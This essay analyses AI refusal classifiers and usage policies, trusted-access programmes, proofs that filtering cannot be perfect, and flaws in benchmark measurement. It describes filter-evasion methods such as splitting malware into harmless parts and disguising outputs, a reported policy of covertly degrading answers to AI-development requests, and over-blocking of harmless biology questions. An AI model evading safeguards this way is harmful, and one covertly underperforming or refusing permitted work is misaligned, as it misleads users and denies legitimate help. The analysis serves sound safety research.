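With Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic introduced a distinction between source code and compiled binaries, which is much easier for a classifier to apply. Anthropic now lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, as it already did with Opus 5. It still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that software companies usually ship to customers.

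Whether a request involves source code or a compiled binary is an indirect sign of who is asking. The people who maintain a program normally have its source code, whereas an attacker often has only the binary. Anthropic says that searching binaries is more commonly an offensive technique, but acknowledges that some people do it for innocent reasons. For example, a hospital engineer checking a medical device may not have access to the manufacturer's source code.

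The distinction also fails in the other direction. Much of the internet depends on open-source software, and anyone can download its source code, so an attacker can search it as easily as a maintainer can. An Anthropic help page limits the permission to finding vulnerabilities in "your own source code". But a classifier can't determine who owns a file, so in practice the permission probably covers anyone's source code.

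For source code, the new rule appears to replace the comparison with other models. The earlier list aimed to block the discovery of very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top experts can find. The September rule allows vulnerability discovery in source code at every access level, with no stated exception for difficult cases. This loosens the policy considerably, especially as Anthropic describes the model underneath Fable 5.1 as its strongest so far at cyber tasks. The company partly offset the change with a wider safety margin, and it still blocks turning a flaw into a working exploit.

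### Biology

Anthropic's public rules on biology are less detailed than its cyber tiers and describe blocked work mostly by subject. Anthropic warns on its help page for the Fable models that they will pass a large fraction of dual-use requests in virology, toxicology, and drug and molecular design to a weaker model. Since Anthropic rewrote these rules in August 2026, Fable 5 should usually help a patient with a blood test result.

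A list of activities, like the one for cybersecurity, would be less useful here because the same work can serve opposite purposes, as with captopril. Anthropic also worries about sophisticated attackers, including state weapons programmes, who know how to exploit this overlap.

In its published threat analysis for Astra, OpenAI describes its current biological safeguards as focused on a novice trying to make a known pathogen, though it is preparing for experts who pursue new ones. It expects a novice to need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so it is less concerned about one answer getting past one layer of protection. That is reasonable for a novice, but less reassuring for an expert who is missing only one piece of information.

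Outsiders can't check biology rules in the same detail as cyber rules. OpenAI tests its safeguards against three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, but shares the scenarios only with selected outside reviewers because publishing them could help somebody make a weapon. This secrecy is sensible, but it means the public can see only which broad subjects the rules mention, not whether they leave out an important step within one of them.

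### Help with building advanced AI

Anthropic also limits how much Fable models help develop the most advanced language models. In its system card for Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company expressed concern about speeding up other AI developers who might not have comparable safeguards. The examples included systems for pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

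When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, this safeguard made the model less effective instead of refusing a request or passing it to another model. Anthropic listed several possible methods, such as rewriting the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations. It disclosed the policy in the system card but did not tell users when the policy affected their work.

AI researchers protested, and Fortune (2026) reported that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, said that a model is misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without the user being told. It argued that the measure looked more like protection of Anthropic's market position than a safety policy, and asked why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier to send these requests to a weaker model.

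Anthropic soon apologised and largely did what Interconnects had suggested. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. It also said a hidden safeguard could target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives.

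This is a real tradeoff, and Anthropic told Fortune that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. But the hidden version had a serious drawback. Users who see a block can complain, rephrase the request or use another model, but they may trust a deliberately worse answer. A researcher comparing models may conclude from such answers that Fable 5 is bad at the task. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim that there were very few false positives, because users had no way to recognise one.

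Anthropic kept the rule, which it now says covers a narrow set of tasks, including infrastructure for distributed training, the design of AI chips and low-level programming for certain non-standard chips. Willison would prefer the company to drop the category. The safety argument and Anthropic's commercial interest both favour restricting rivals here, so readers can't tell from the rule's wording which mattered more. OpenAI's two-stage check does not cover this topic.

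### What the model may reveal about itself

Anthropic blocks outright attempts to extract Fable's private reasoning. Competitors could use this reasoning to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Interconnects assumes that it is especially valuable for this purpose. Anthropic seems to have become stricter, since at launch it sent requests to Opus 4.8 when its distillation classifier flagged them.

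Anthropic publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. It doesn't consider their disclosure a cybersecurity risk and doesn't try to prevent it. Posting Claude's system prompt is therefore not proof of a jailbreak, because these classifiers weren't meant to block its disclosure.

Anthropic's openness about its own prompts is less helpful to companies that build products on Claude, because they write their own system prompts. Those prompts may contain information the companies want to keep private, and these classifiers don't protect it.

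### OpenAI's and Google's cyber rules

OpenAI defines cyber abuse by permission as well as by result. On its help page for Daybreak, its trusted access programme for security work, OpenAI forbids using its services to compromise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. This includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised. A tester hired by a bank to break into its network is therefore acceptable, while a thief doing the same is committing abuse.

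This rule makes sense for people but is hard for a classifier to apply, and the bank's tester poses the same problem under OpenAI's rules as under Anthropic's. OpenAI therefore also distinguishes between tasks. The general version of Astra will review code and write patches but will refuse to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

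Anthropic may draw the line for Fable 5.1 in a slightly different place from OpenAI. It permits the model to write an input that demonstrates a vulnerability, but not a working exploit. People use "proof of concept" for both an input that merely crashes a program and one that takes control of it. Anthropic might therefore allow a request for the first kind that OpenAI would not, or the two companies might be describing the same boundary in different words. Their published rules are too brief to settle this.

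OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher-risk. It trained Astra to refuse, for these accounts, most dual-use cyber requests that the model would normally answer. This refusal is trained into the model and does not involve a classifier. OpenAI says it may also temporarily cut off an API customer's access to certain models when suspicious cyber activity in the customer's traffic exceeds set thresholds.

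Google restricts access to an entire model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which specialises in finding and fixing vulnerabilities. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reports that Google announced the model in July 2026 and at first reserved it for governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives partners access to Gemini models for cyber defence. These partners may carry out dual-use tasks such as reverse engineering and authorised attack simulations, but only for defence or academic research.

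### The broad categories of open guard models

Some guard models are open, so other developers can add them to their own systems. They usually cover many more subjects than the classifiers described so far, but in much less detail. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024, sorts unsafe text into 14 categories. Thirteen follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and include violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Meta added the fourteenth, for abuse of code interpreters, which let a model run programs. MLCommons later used 12 categories in its AILuminate safety benchmark.

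Llama Guard's category of non-violent crimes includes fraud, which Anthropic leaves out of its cyber rules. The category also covers hacking, burglary and drug offences, with no separate rule for source code or for flaws that other models can find. Llama Guard's category for specialised medical, legal and financial advice could include a detailed interpretation of a patient's blood test, although Anthropic rewrote its biology rules to allow this kind of help.

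The schemes differ even on a routine security task. Suppose a company finds malware on one of its computers, and an employee asks a model to explain what the program does:

| Scheme | How it treats the request |
|---|---|
| Fable 5's cyber tiers | Benign, so the classifier should allow it |
| Claude's Cyber Verification Program | Work that classifiers may interrupt, and a reason to apply for the lowest level of trusted access |
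| OpenAI's Daybreak | Defensive work for which approved users get fewer refusals on some models |
| Google's Fairwind Program | A restricted dual-use task, open to partners for defence or academic research |
| Llama Guard 3 | Probably safe, unless the reply helps somebody commit a crime |

The first two rows come from the same company and are compatible if the interruptions are mistakes or part of the safety margin. But a security worker who read only the tiers would expect fewer interruptions than one who read only the help page.

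These differences affect test scores because a test set has to label the malware request as harmful or harmless. If the label is "harmful", a classifier that follows Anthropic's tiers will appear to miss it. If the label is "harmless", a classifier that blocks the request until the user has been vetted will appear to make a mistake. Either way, the score partly measures whether the developer and the test's authors agree about policy.

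### Coverage that depends on who asks

Trusted access programmes exist because a request seldom shows whether the user has permission. The developer vets a person or organisation and then loosens the classifiers for them, so two people can send identical requests and get different results. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security worker, describes how Anthropic's coding tool blocked one of his requests. He applied to the company's programme, and a few days later Anthropic approved him for dual-use work.

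Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels:

- Defense Access is for work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. It is open only to organisations, with up to 75 approved users each.
- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks. An organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application in collaboration with the US government.

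Some activities remain off limits at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. This list is shorter than the prohibited tier for Fable 5, which also includes malware development and the infrastructure that attackers use to control malware. Red Team Access covers "offensive tool development", which could include some of the same work. Under an earlier version of the programme for Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic did not let users unlock prohibited activities through the ordinary application. It may now be willing to relax part of the prohibited tier for some organisations, but the wording is ambiguous.

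OpenAI began its own programme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The programme now has two levels, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised offensive work. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but they would need Red to get fewer refusals on GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra. Users also have to turn on the looser rules, which are off by default in the Codex app. An approved malware analyst may therefore get a refusal because she chose the wrong model or forgot to change the setting, even though OpenAI has no objection to her work.

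Vetting gives a developer far better evidence about a user than the user's own claim to be a penetration tester. Anthropic asks individuals for a government identity document and red teams for evidence such as certifications, public research or a redacted test report. But approval of a user doesn't extend to each later request. OpenAI's threat analysis includes attackers who take over trusted accounts and approved users who go beyond the agreed scope. Both companies therefore add security requirements, and Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse.

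Approval under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers only cybersecurity. It doesn't change the company's biology classifiers, and life scientists have to apply to a separate programme.

A developer can also limit what users receive from a powerful model instead of vetting each user. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly, and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a patch or a security alert. Claude Security takes this approach. It scans a customer's code and suggests fixes using Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than Fable 5.1, and is available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Companies can also apply to build similar defensive products on Anthropic's models, but not yet products that let customers prompt the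 model themselves.

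## Theoretical reasons why coverage cannot be complete

More training data won't help a classifier distinguish a bank's penetration tester from a thief, because both can send exactly the same words. More data won't remove other limits either, and researchers have proved several of these mathematically, though under assumptions that real systems don't always meet.

### The same words from different people

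Suppose that many people send the same text and that a share p of them mean harm. A rule that reads only the text has to treat them all alike. If it blocks the text, it wrongly stops the harmless share, 1 − p. If it allows the text, it misses the harmful share, p. The best it can do is make the smaller of these errors, so

error rate ≥ min(p, 1 − p).

Blocking at random doesn't help. If the rule blocks each copy with probability q, its error rate is

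p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

This changes linearly as q rises from 0 to 1, so its lowest value is always at q = 0 or q = 1.

Take 1,000 identical requests, 5 of them harmful:

| Rule | Misses | False positives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Block all | 0 | 995 | 995 |
| Block half at random (average) | 2.5 | 497.5 | 500 |

Allowing everything produces by far the fewest errors, but counting errors this way treats a miss and a false positive as equally bad. If a miss does k times as much damage as a false positive, blocking everything is better when 5k exceeds 995, or when k exceeds 199. A developer could easily believe that helping one person spread a dangerous virus is worse than refusing 199 biologists. The same developer would probably allow a request to scan a public website.

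A classifier can use the differences between texts in real traffic. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best possible tradeoff between blocking harmless users and letting harmful ones through. The ideal classifier blocks the texts that harmful users are most likely to send relative to harmless ones. Even this classifier can't avoid some error on texts that both groups send. Nobody knows how often each group sends each text in practice, so the argument proves that some error is unavoidable but doesn't show how much.

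*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that classifiers improve when their training includes stating the user's goal. This can help when the wording reveals the goal, but a classifier cannot distinguish between two identical requests with different purposes from the text alone. Human readers also struggle with ambiguous requests. In a user study in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), 35% of responses to an ambiguous request about a cyberattack favoured refusal and 42% were neutral or unsure.

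Giving the classifier information about the sender as well as the text can reduce false positives. Suppose the developer has vetted 400 of the 1,000 senders, and none of those 400 means harm. Allowing their requests and blocking the other 600 stops all 5 harmful requests with 595 false positives instead of 995. This is the argument for trusted access. But the smallest possible number of errors is still 5, which the developer gets by allowing everyone. Reducing it further requires a signal that identifies a group in which most people mean harm. If account histories pointed to 6 senders, 4 of them harmful, blocking only those 6 would cause 2 false positives and 1 miss, for a total of 3 errors. A signal that strong is hard to find, and a careful attacker will keep a clean history.

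The bound also assumes that the only choices are to block or allow a request. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses a middle category for requests whose intent is unclear, which a model can answer in a limited way. The tester and the thief would then both get an explanation of a flaw without a working exploit. This is more useful to the harmless user than a refusal, and less useful to the harmful one than a full answer.

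Giving a limited answer works only if the useful part can be separated from the dangerous part, and models don't yet separate the two reliably. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task, and reports that small changes in wording often alter their behaviour on the ambiguous version. Classifiers can't write limited answers, and their closest alternative is fallback.

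### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

Malware consists largely of functions that ordinary software also needs. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a user who knows how these functions fit together can ask for them in separate conversations, receive answers that each comply with the rules, and assemble the malware afterwards.

In the simplest case, two parts, A and B, are each harmless alone, and a rule forbids anyone to obtain both. A filter that judges each request separately cannot enforce this rule and also allow everything it permits. If the filter allows both parts, a user can obtain the forbidden combination, and if it blocks one of them, it also stops everyone who wants that part for an innocent reason.

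Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two AI agents may reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it on its own, when the goal requires an ability from each. A developer therefore cannot certify a system as safe by checking its components one at a time. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

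*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) measures how often this might matter for "skills", add-ons that give an agent an ability such as reading files or sending data over the internet. The researchers scanned 211,575 pairs of skills that had each passed a safety rule alone. The same rule flagged 22.25% of the pairs, for instance because one skill could read private files and the other could send them out. But when people reviewed a sample, they judged only about 18% of the flags valid, which suggests that roughly 4% of pairs have a real problem. That is still a lot, but the review also shows that checking combinations produces many false positives.

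Glukhov and colleagues argue that if a filter allows even two different replies, each reply can carry one bit of information, so in principle a capable model could pass on any forbidden text through enough separate answers. The practical threat seems remote, because the filter on requests would have to let the necessary instructions through and a single page of text would take thousands of requests. But it means that no output filter, however strict, can guarantee safety while the model remains useful.

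The more realistic version also has limits. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the user has to know the structure of the whole and which parts to request. For example, a model that will supply any letter of the alphabet reveals nothing to someone who must already know the text to put the letters in order. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) adds that dividing up a task gives an attacker a real advantage only if the task is hard, because a weak model without safeguards can complete easy ones. If the weak model completes 70% of a set of harmful tasks and the guarded model, given the tasks in pieces, completes 75%, the guarded model has added only 5 percentage points.

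A developer can also judge the pieces together. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's current action against its earlier ones. When tested without the rules that connect where data comes from with where it goes, the system still judged single actions correctly but failed to stop forbidden combinations. Spera shows that an algorithm can quickly work out everything a set of abilities makes possible, given a list of which abilities combine to produce which others.

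Listing the combinations to check is difficult. The skills study has as many pairs as 651 skills would form, and that many skills would also form about 45.8 million groups of three. For conversations in ordinary language, nobody has a complete list of the parts, let alone their combinations. A check on combinations is also limited to the activity its operator can observe. OpenAI already monitors some users across conversations, but it cannot see what the same person asks another company's model.

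### Judging a text by what it does

A rule against malware concerns what a program does when run. Two programs can look completely different and do the same thing, so a filter cannot rely on comparing the text with a list. Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem (1953) to such rules. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a given class, unless that class contains every behaviour or none.

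No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever deletes a file. Suppose one could. For any program P, a programmer could write a second program that simulates P without touching any files, then deletes a file if P finishes. Running the checker on the second program would show whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

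A rule is decidable if some algorithm gives the right verdict on every text. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter for a rule exists if and only if the rule is decidable.

If the rule is undecidable, no algorithm can give the right verdict on every text, so no filter can be perfect. If a filter made only a finite number of errors, a programmer could make it perfect by adding a list of corrections. Every filter must therefore make infinitely many errors, and a filter that never misses a forbidden text must block infinitely many permitted ones. This is also true when the filter is a language model.

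The theorem's conclusion of infinitely many errors doesn't strictly apply to any real product, because real models have a maximum output length and can produce only a finite number of texts. In principle, a table with the correct verdict for each text would be a perfect filter. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens could produce about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts, too many for anyone to build the table. Glukhov and colleagues concede the point about length, but cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

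The theorem also doesn't give a failure rate. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted texts less often than that rate. The filter passes the permitted texts in a large enough finite set of common texts and blocks everything else. It makes infinitely many errors, but all of them are on texts that hardly anyone would ever see. As with the table, proving that such a filter exists is much easier than building it.

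Attackers don't choose their texts at random, though, so a low average error can hide a serious loss. Let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. Amer and colleagues give the bound

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ.

If 10 uses in a million come from attackers, 5% of those succeed, and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least 0.00001 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $0.50 per use. That is $500,000 per million uses, even though the filter misses only one request in two million. This bound does not depend on undecidability, so it also holds for rules that are easy to decide. It is probably more useful to a developer than the theorem, because testing can give at least a rough estimate of σ.

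A second theorem by Glukhov and colleagues does apply to outputs of limited length. It concerns a model that can disguise its reply in a way the user can reverse but the filter cannot. Any innocent-looking reply could then be a forbidden one in disguise. If the rules treat a disguised text as equivalent to the original, the filter has to forbid everything or allow everything.

The conclusion follows only for a filter that reads the reply alone. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem does not hold if the filter also reads the request, as an exchange classifier does, because the request may reveal the disguise. The theorem also assumes that the model can apply any disguise perfectly, but Claude Opus 4 answered far fewer science questions correctly when it had to disguise its answers.

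Some rules don't have this problem. A computer can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, although matching phrases reveals little about a text's meaning. More usefully, Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees each action before the agent takes it and can block it. The monitor doesn't have to predict whether a program will delete a database, because it can block the deletion when the program attempts it.

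This is a good argument for controlling what agents do as well as what they write. Controlling actions helps much less when the harm lies in the text itself. If a model writes instructions for making a toxin, it has finished its reply before anyone acts on them, so the monitor can no longer intervene.

### A filter weaker than the model

Even when a perfect filter exists, it may take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that have much less computing time than the model they protect. Their main theorem has four assumptions:

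- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Its developers can send the model prompts and see the answers while they train the filter, but the filter does not have full access to the model's internals when in use.
- Harmless prompts are very varied, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take a set amount of time to solve, even for someone with many computers working in parallel.

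Under these assumptions, for any such source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from the harmless ones. The model can interpret the harmful prompts because it has more computing time than the filter.

The theorem shows that some models are impossible to protect with a fast external filter, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have turned out to be real before. They cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, in which the thief used a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. This is a fair warning against complacency, but one case doesn't show how often theoretical weaknesses become practical ones.

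They also prove stronger results for more unusual situations. If the model secretly cooperates with malicious users, even a filter with far more computing time can fail. The problem also remains when the filter can rewrite prompts, under a further assumption about watermarks that survive editing.

Another theorem by Ball and colleagues covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model, but in the proof they choose the standard of harm as well as the model. The theorem therefore matters most where harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. It has little bearing on instructions for making a known poison, which an expert can recognise much more easily.

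The main theorem's assumptions only partly fit real systems. Developers do use classifiers that need much less compute than the model, as the theorem assumes. But Anthropic's latest published design begins with a probe that reads activations, and the theorem doesn't cover filters with access to the model's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) similarly argues for detecting harm from a model's internal states, on the grounds that external filters have no access to them.

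Ball and colleagues would probably welcome this, since they conclude that safety requires more than an external filter. But avoiding an impossibility theorem only means that a good filter may be possible. Google's probes also read activations, and newly written disguises often got past them.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for signs of such a limit in real models. They gave several kinds of filter increasing amounts of computation and measured the rate of harmful outputs that remained. The rate fell at first and then levelled off above zero for every model and filter they tried.

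This is weak evidence for a fundamental limit. Dutt and colleagues identified harmful outputs with a keyword-based test, which could mistake a harmless explanation for a dangerous one, so some of the remaining harm they counted may be false positives. Their filters also relied largely on keywords and simple rules, and the rate of harmful outputs might level off much lower with a trained classifier. They also argue on theoretical grounds that training that only makes harmful outputs less likely never makes them impossible. This is true, but the remaining probability could be negligible, such as one in a trillion.

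The cryptographic assumption depends on which time-lock puzzle is used. The best-known one relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which a powerful enough quantum computer could do. Ball and colleagues mention newer puzzles based on lattices, which are mathematical grids, as a possible replacement. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, Anthropic has found a quantum attack on certain problems that use lattices with extra structure. The attack is far from practical, and other results from the same work strengthen the case for lattices without that structure.

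None of this refutes the theorem, but it shows that the result does depend on its cryptographic assumptions. If every kind of time-lock puzzle were broken, the proof that some filters are impossible would no longer hold, but developers still wouldn't have a filter that works.

### Requests nobody foresaw

The arguments so far take the rules as given, but the rules themselves are incomplete, because people can write them only about what they have thought of and users can ask for anything. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison of the objectives in AI training to contracts, which are always incomplete. When something unexpected happens, companies can renegotiate a contract or go to court, but a classifier has to classify the request immediately.

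A refusal classifier scores every request, even one that fits no rule, and the system then blocks or allows it. Allowing all such requests lets through new kinds of harm, while blocking them all stops new kinds of legitimate work. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that the examples developers use to train models' behaviour cover an almost unlimited range of conversations very thinly, and that the resulting models are often too cautious. The same should apply to classifiers, which also learn from examples.

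A new example came from cryptography in December 2026. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) report that, while testing unreleased models of their own, each company found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. Both are now strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping with new attacks of this kind.

Nobody could have written a rule about these particular weaknesses before anyone knew of them, but the companies may already have had a general rule against helping to break widely used encryption. The statement mentions increased safeguards without explaining whether the rules changed. The example therefore shows that developers may have to revisit their coverage when models gain new abilities, but it doesn't prove that the old rules had a gap.

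Broad rules are the natural reply to this argument, but they also cover much good research. A rule against "helping to break widely used encryption" covers attacks that nobody has invented, at least if a capable model applies the written rule directly. But Anthropic and OpenAI themselves argue that people come to trust cryptographic systems because they survive repeated attempts to break them, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. A classifier that blocked all such attempts would hinder the people who make encryption safer.

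Amer and colleagues generalise this point, arguing that even perfect enforcement would not show that a rule was good, because the blocked outputs might include a warning or a remedy that somebody needed. They add that their theorem shows only that a developer cannot assume blocked outputs are worthless, not that useful outputs are actually blocked. This is a reason to doubt that blocking more is always safer.

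A developer who instead writes rules for what is safe, and blocks everything else, also faces a limit. Amer and colleagues prove that no procedure can list all the programs that never perform a given harmful action without also listing some that do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a similar limit for the rules that control AI agents. A list of only safe programs can still be long and useful, but it will always leave some out.

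### Making misuse expensive

If no filter can be perfect, it makes little sense for a policy to demand perfection. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state how many errors it tolerates, for what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer might do this by measuring how much time safeguards add to an attack. Some of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

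The method begins with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. Hired testers try to get answers to them, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer then adds time for safeguards that are easier to test separately, such as closing accounts and checking identities. Finally, it combines the result with experts' estimates of how long a harmful project would take and how many people would persist for that long.

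An invented example shows why an imperfect filter can be enough. Suppose that 1,000 people have some interest in causing a certain kind of harm, and that most would give up if it took too long:

| Situation | Weeks of work needed | People who would persist |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 60 | 3 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 40 |
| Model with safeguards that take 30 weeks to evade | 50 | 5 |

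The model leads to 37 additional attempts without safeguards and 2 with them, even though every harmful request still eventually gets an answer. If evading the safeguards took 45 weeks, the whole project would take 65, and an attacker would do better without the model. Clymer and colleagues use probabilities of success instead of a fixed number of weeks, but the principle is the same.

This is the best answer to the impossibility theorems because the developer accepts that some requests will get through and assesses whether that changes what attackers can do. It also gives the other safeguards a clear purpose. Closing an account makes each failed attempt a bigger setback for the attacker, even though it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. The hypothetical developer in the paper also pays people who report jailbreaks and updates its classifiers every 24 hours, so a method that worked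 last week may no longer work.

However, if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of blocked requests, everyone else can skip most of the 30 weeks. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release and forecast the risk a month ahead, so it can fix the safeguards or restrict access before the risk exceeds its limit. The risk stays within that limit only if the developer learns of the jailbreak soon enough.

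The method also depends on foresight. If the experts leave a route to disaster out of their representative requests, the testers won't measure how hard it is to get help with that route. The example covers only novices with less than $30,000. Safeguards that delay a novice by months could delay an expert much less, because the expert needs fewer answers.

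## What tests on fixed sets of requests show

The easiest way to test a refusal classifier is to run it on a set of requests labelled harmful or harmless and count the errors. Anyone who has the set can repeat the test and compare several systems on it. But the score depends heavily on who chose and labelled the requests, and for the strongest models that was often the developer.

### Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1

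In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports three such tests of the cyber classifiers:

| What the test measures | Where the requests came from | Who labelled them | Result for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on harmful cyber requests | Anthropic's own set | Not stated | Flagged every example in every category |
| Blocks on vulnerability finding | Real traffic picked out by monitoring probes | A language model | In source code, fewer blocks than Fable 5 and about as many as Opus 5 |
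| Blocks on defensive coding | Real traffic to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | A language model | Far fewer blocks than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 |

The recall test covers the prohibited and high-risk tiers. A test is saturated when systems get full marks on it, because it can then no longer rank them. Suppose the set had 200 harmful requests, and one classifier missed 1 harmful request in 1,000 while another missed 1 in 200. The first would have an 82% chance of a perfect score and the second a 37% chance. Both could score 100%, although the second lets through five times as many harmful requests on average.

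A classifier with a perfect test score can still miss harmful requests. If it catches all n examples, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from zero to about 3.7 ÷ n, or 1.8% for 200 examples. This assumes the examples are a random sample of harmful requests. Anthropic wrote the rules, trained the classifiers on them and ran the test, so the result mainly shows that the classifiers learned the intended categories.

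Benchmarks of hacking ability provide a rougher check on recall. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired so consistently on the ones Anthropic tried that the model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, its fallback. Outside researchers helped build some of these benchmarks, including ExploitGym, which came from UC Berkeley, Anthropic and several other institutions. It contains 869 real vulnerabilities that the model has to turn into working attacks. But the offensive aim of such tasks is explicit, so they are some of the easiest harmful requests to recognise.

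On vulnerability finding, Anthropic describes only Sonnet 5 as failing to block every search in compiled binaries. Fable 5.1 did slightly better than Opus 5 overall, though Anthropic thinks the difference is probably noise.

Real requests are better test material than invented ones, but a language model labelled these, and even a few labelling errors can distort the measured block rate when blocks are rare. Suppose 1,000 sessions are labelled defensive, 30 of them incorrectly. If the classifier rightly blocks those 30 and wrongly blocks 20 of the other 970, the measured block rate is 5%, although the true rate for defensive work is about 2%. Labelling errors can also hide wrongful blocks. If the labeller and the classifier both misclassify a hospital's incident response as an attack, the session is left out of the defensive set and the wrongful block isn't counted.

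The sample leaves out any search for vulnerabilities that the monitoring probes classified as ordinary programming. The defensive coding requests came from people using weaker models than Fable 5.1, who may not have asked for work that those models couldn't do.

### The 120 exam questions

Tests of over-blocking go back to XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024), two collections of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Researchers used them mostly to study trained refusal, and both predate the classifiers on today's strongest models.

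*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small independent test from June 2026. The tester sent 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, to Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool. The classifier blocked 43. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same setup, which is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards caused the blocks.

| Subject | Blocked | 95% confidence interval |
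|---|---|---|
| School biology | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| School mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |

The intervals, calculated here from the counts, are very wide because each subject had only 15 questions. They also assume random sampling, but the test used the first 15 questions in each subject. The test clearly shows that the classifier blocked a lot of harmless biology questions, but not that the true rate was 100% in biology or zero in mathematics.

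The evidence is weak for the tester's most striking claim, that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology. Only four questions in the two subjects got through, all of them in virology. If the classifier had blocked both subjects at the same rate, all four would still fall in one subject by chance about one time in ten.

Anthropic's launch classifier was built to stop almost every biology question, so the tester is probably wrong to call the biology blocks a misfire. One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes, which is not dangerous in itself. The problem was more likely that the safety margin was too wide than that the classifier applied it badly.

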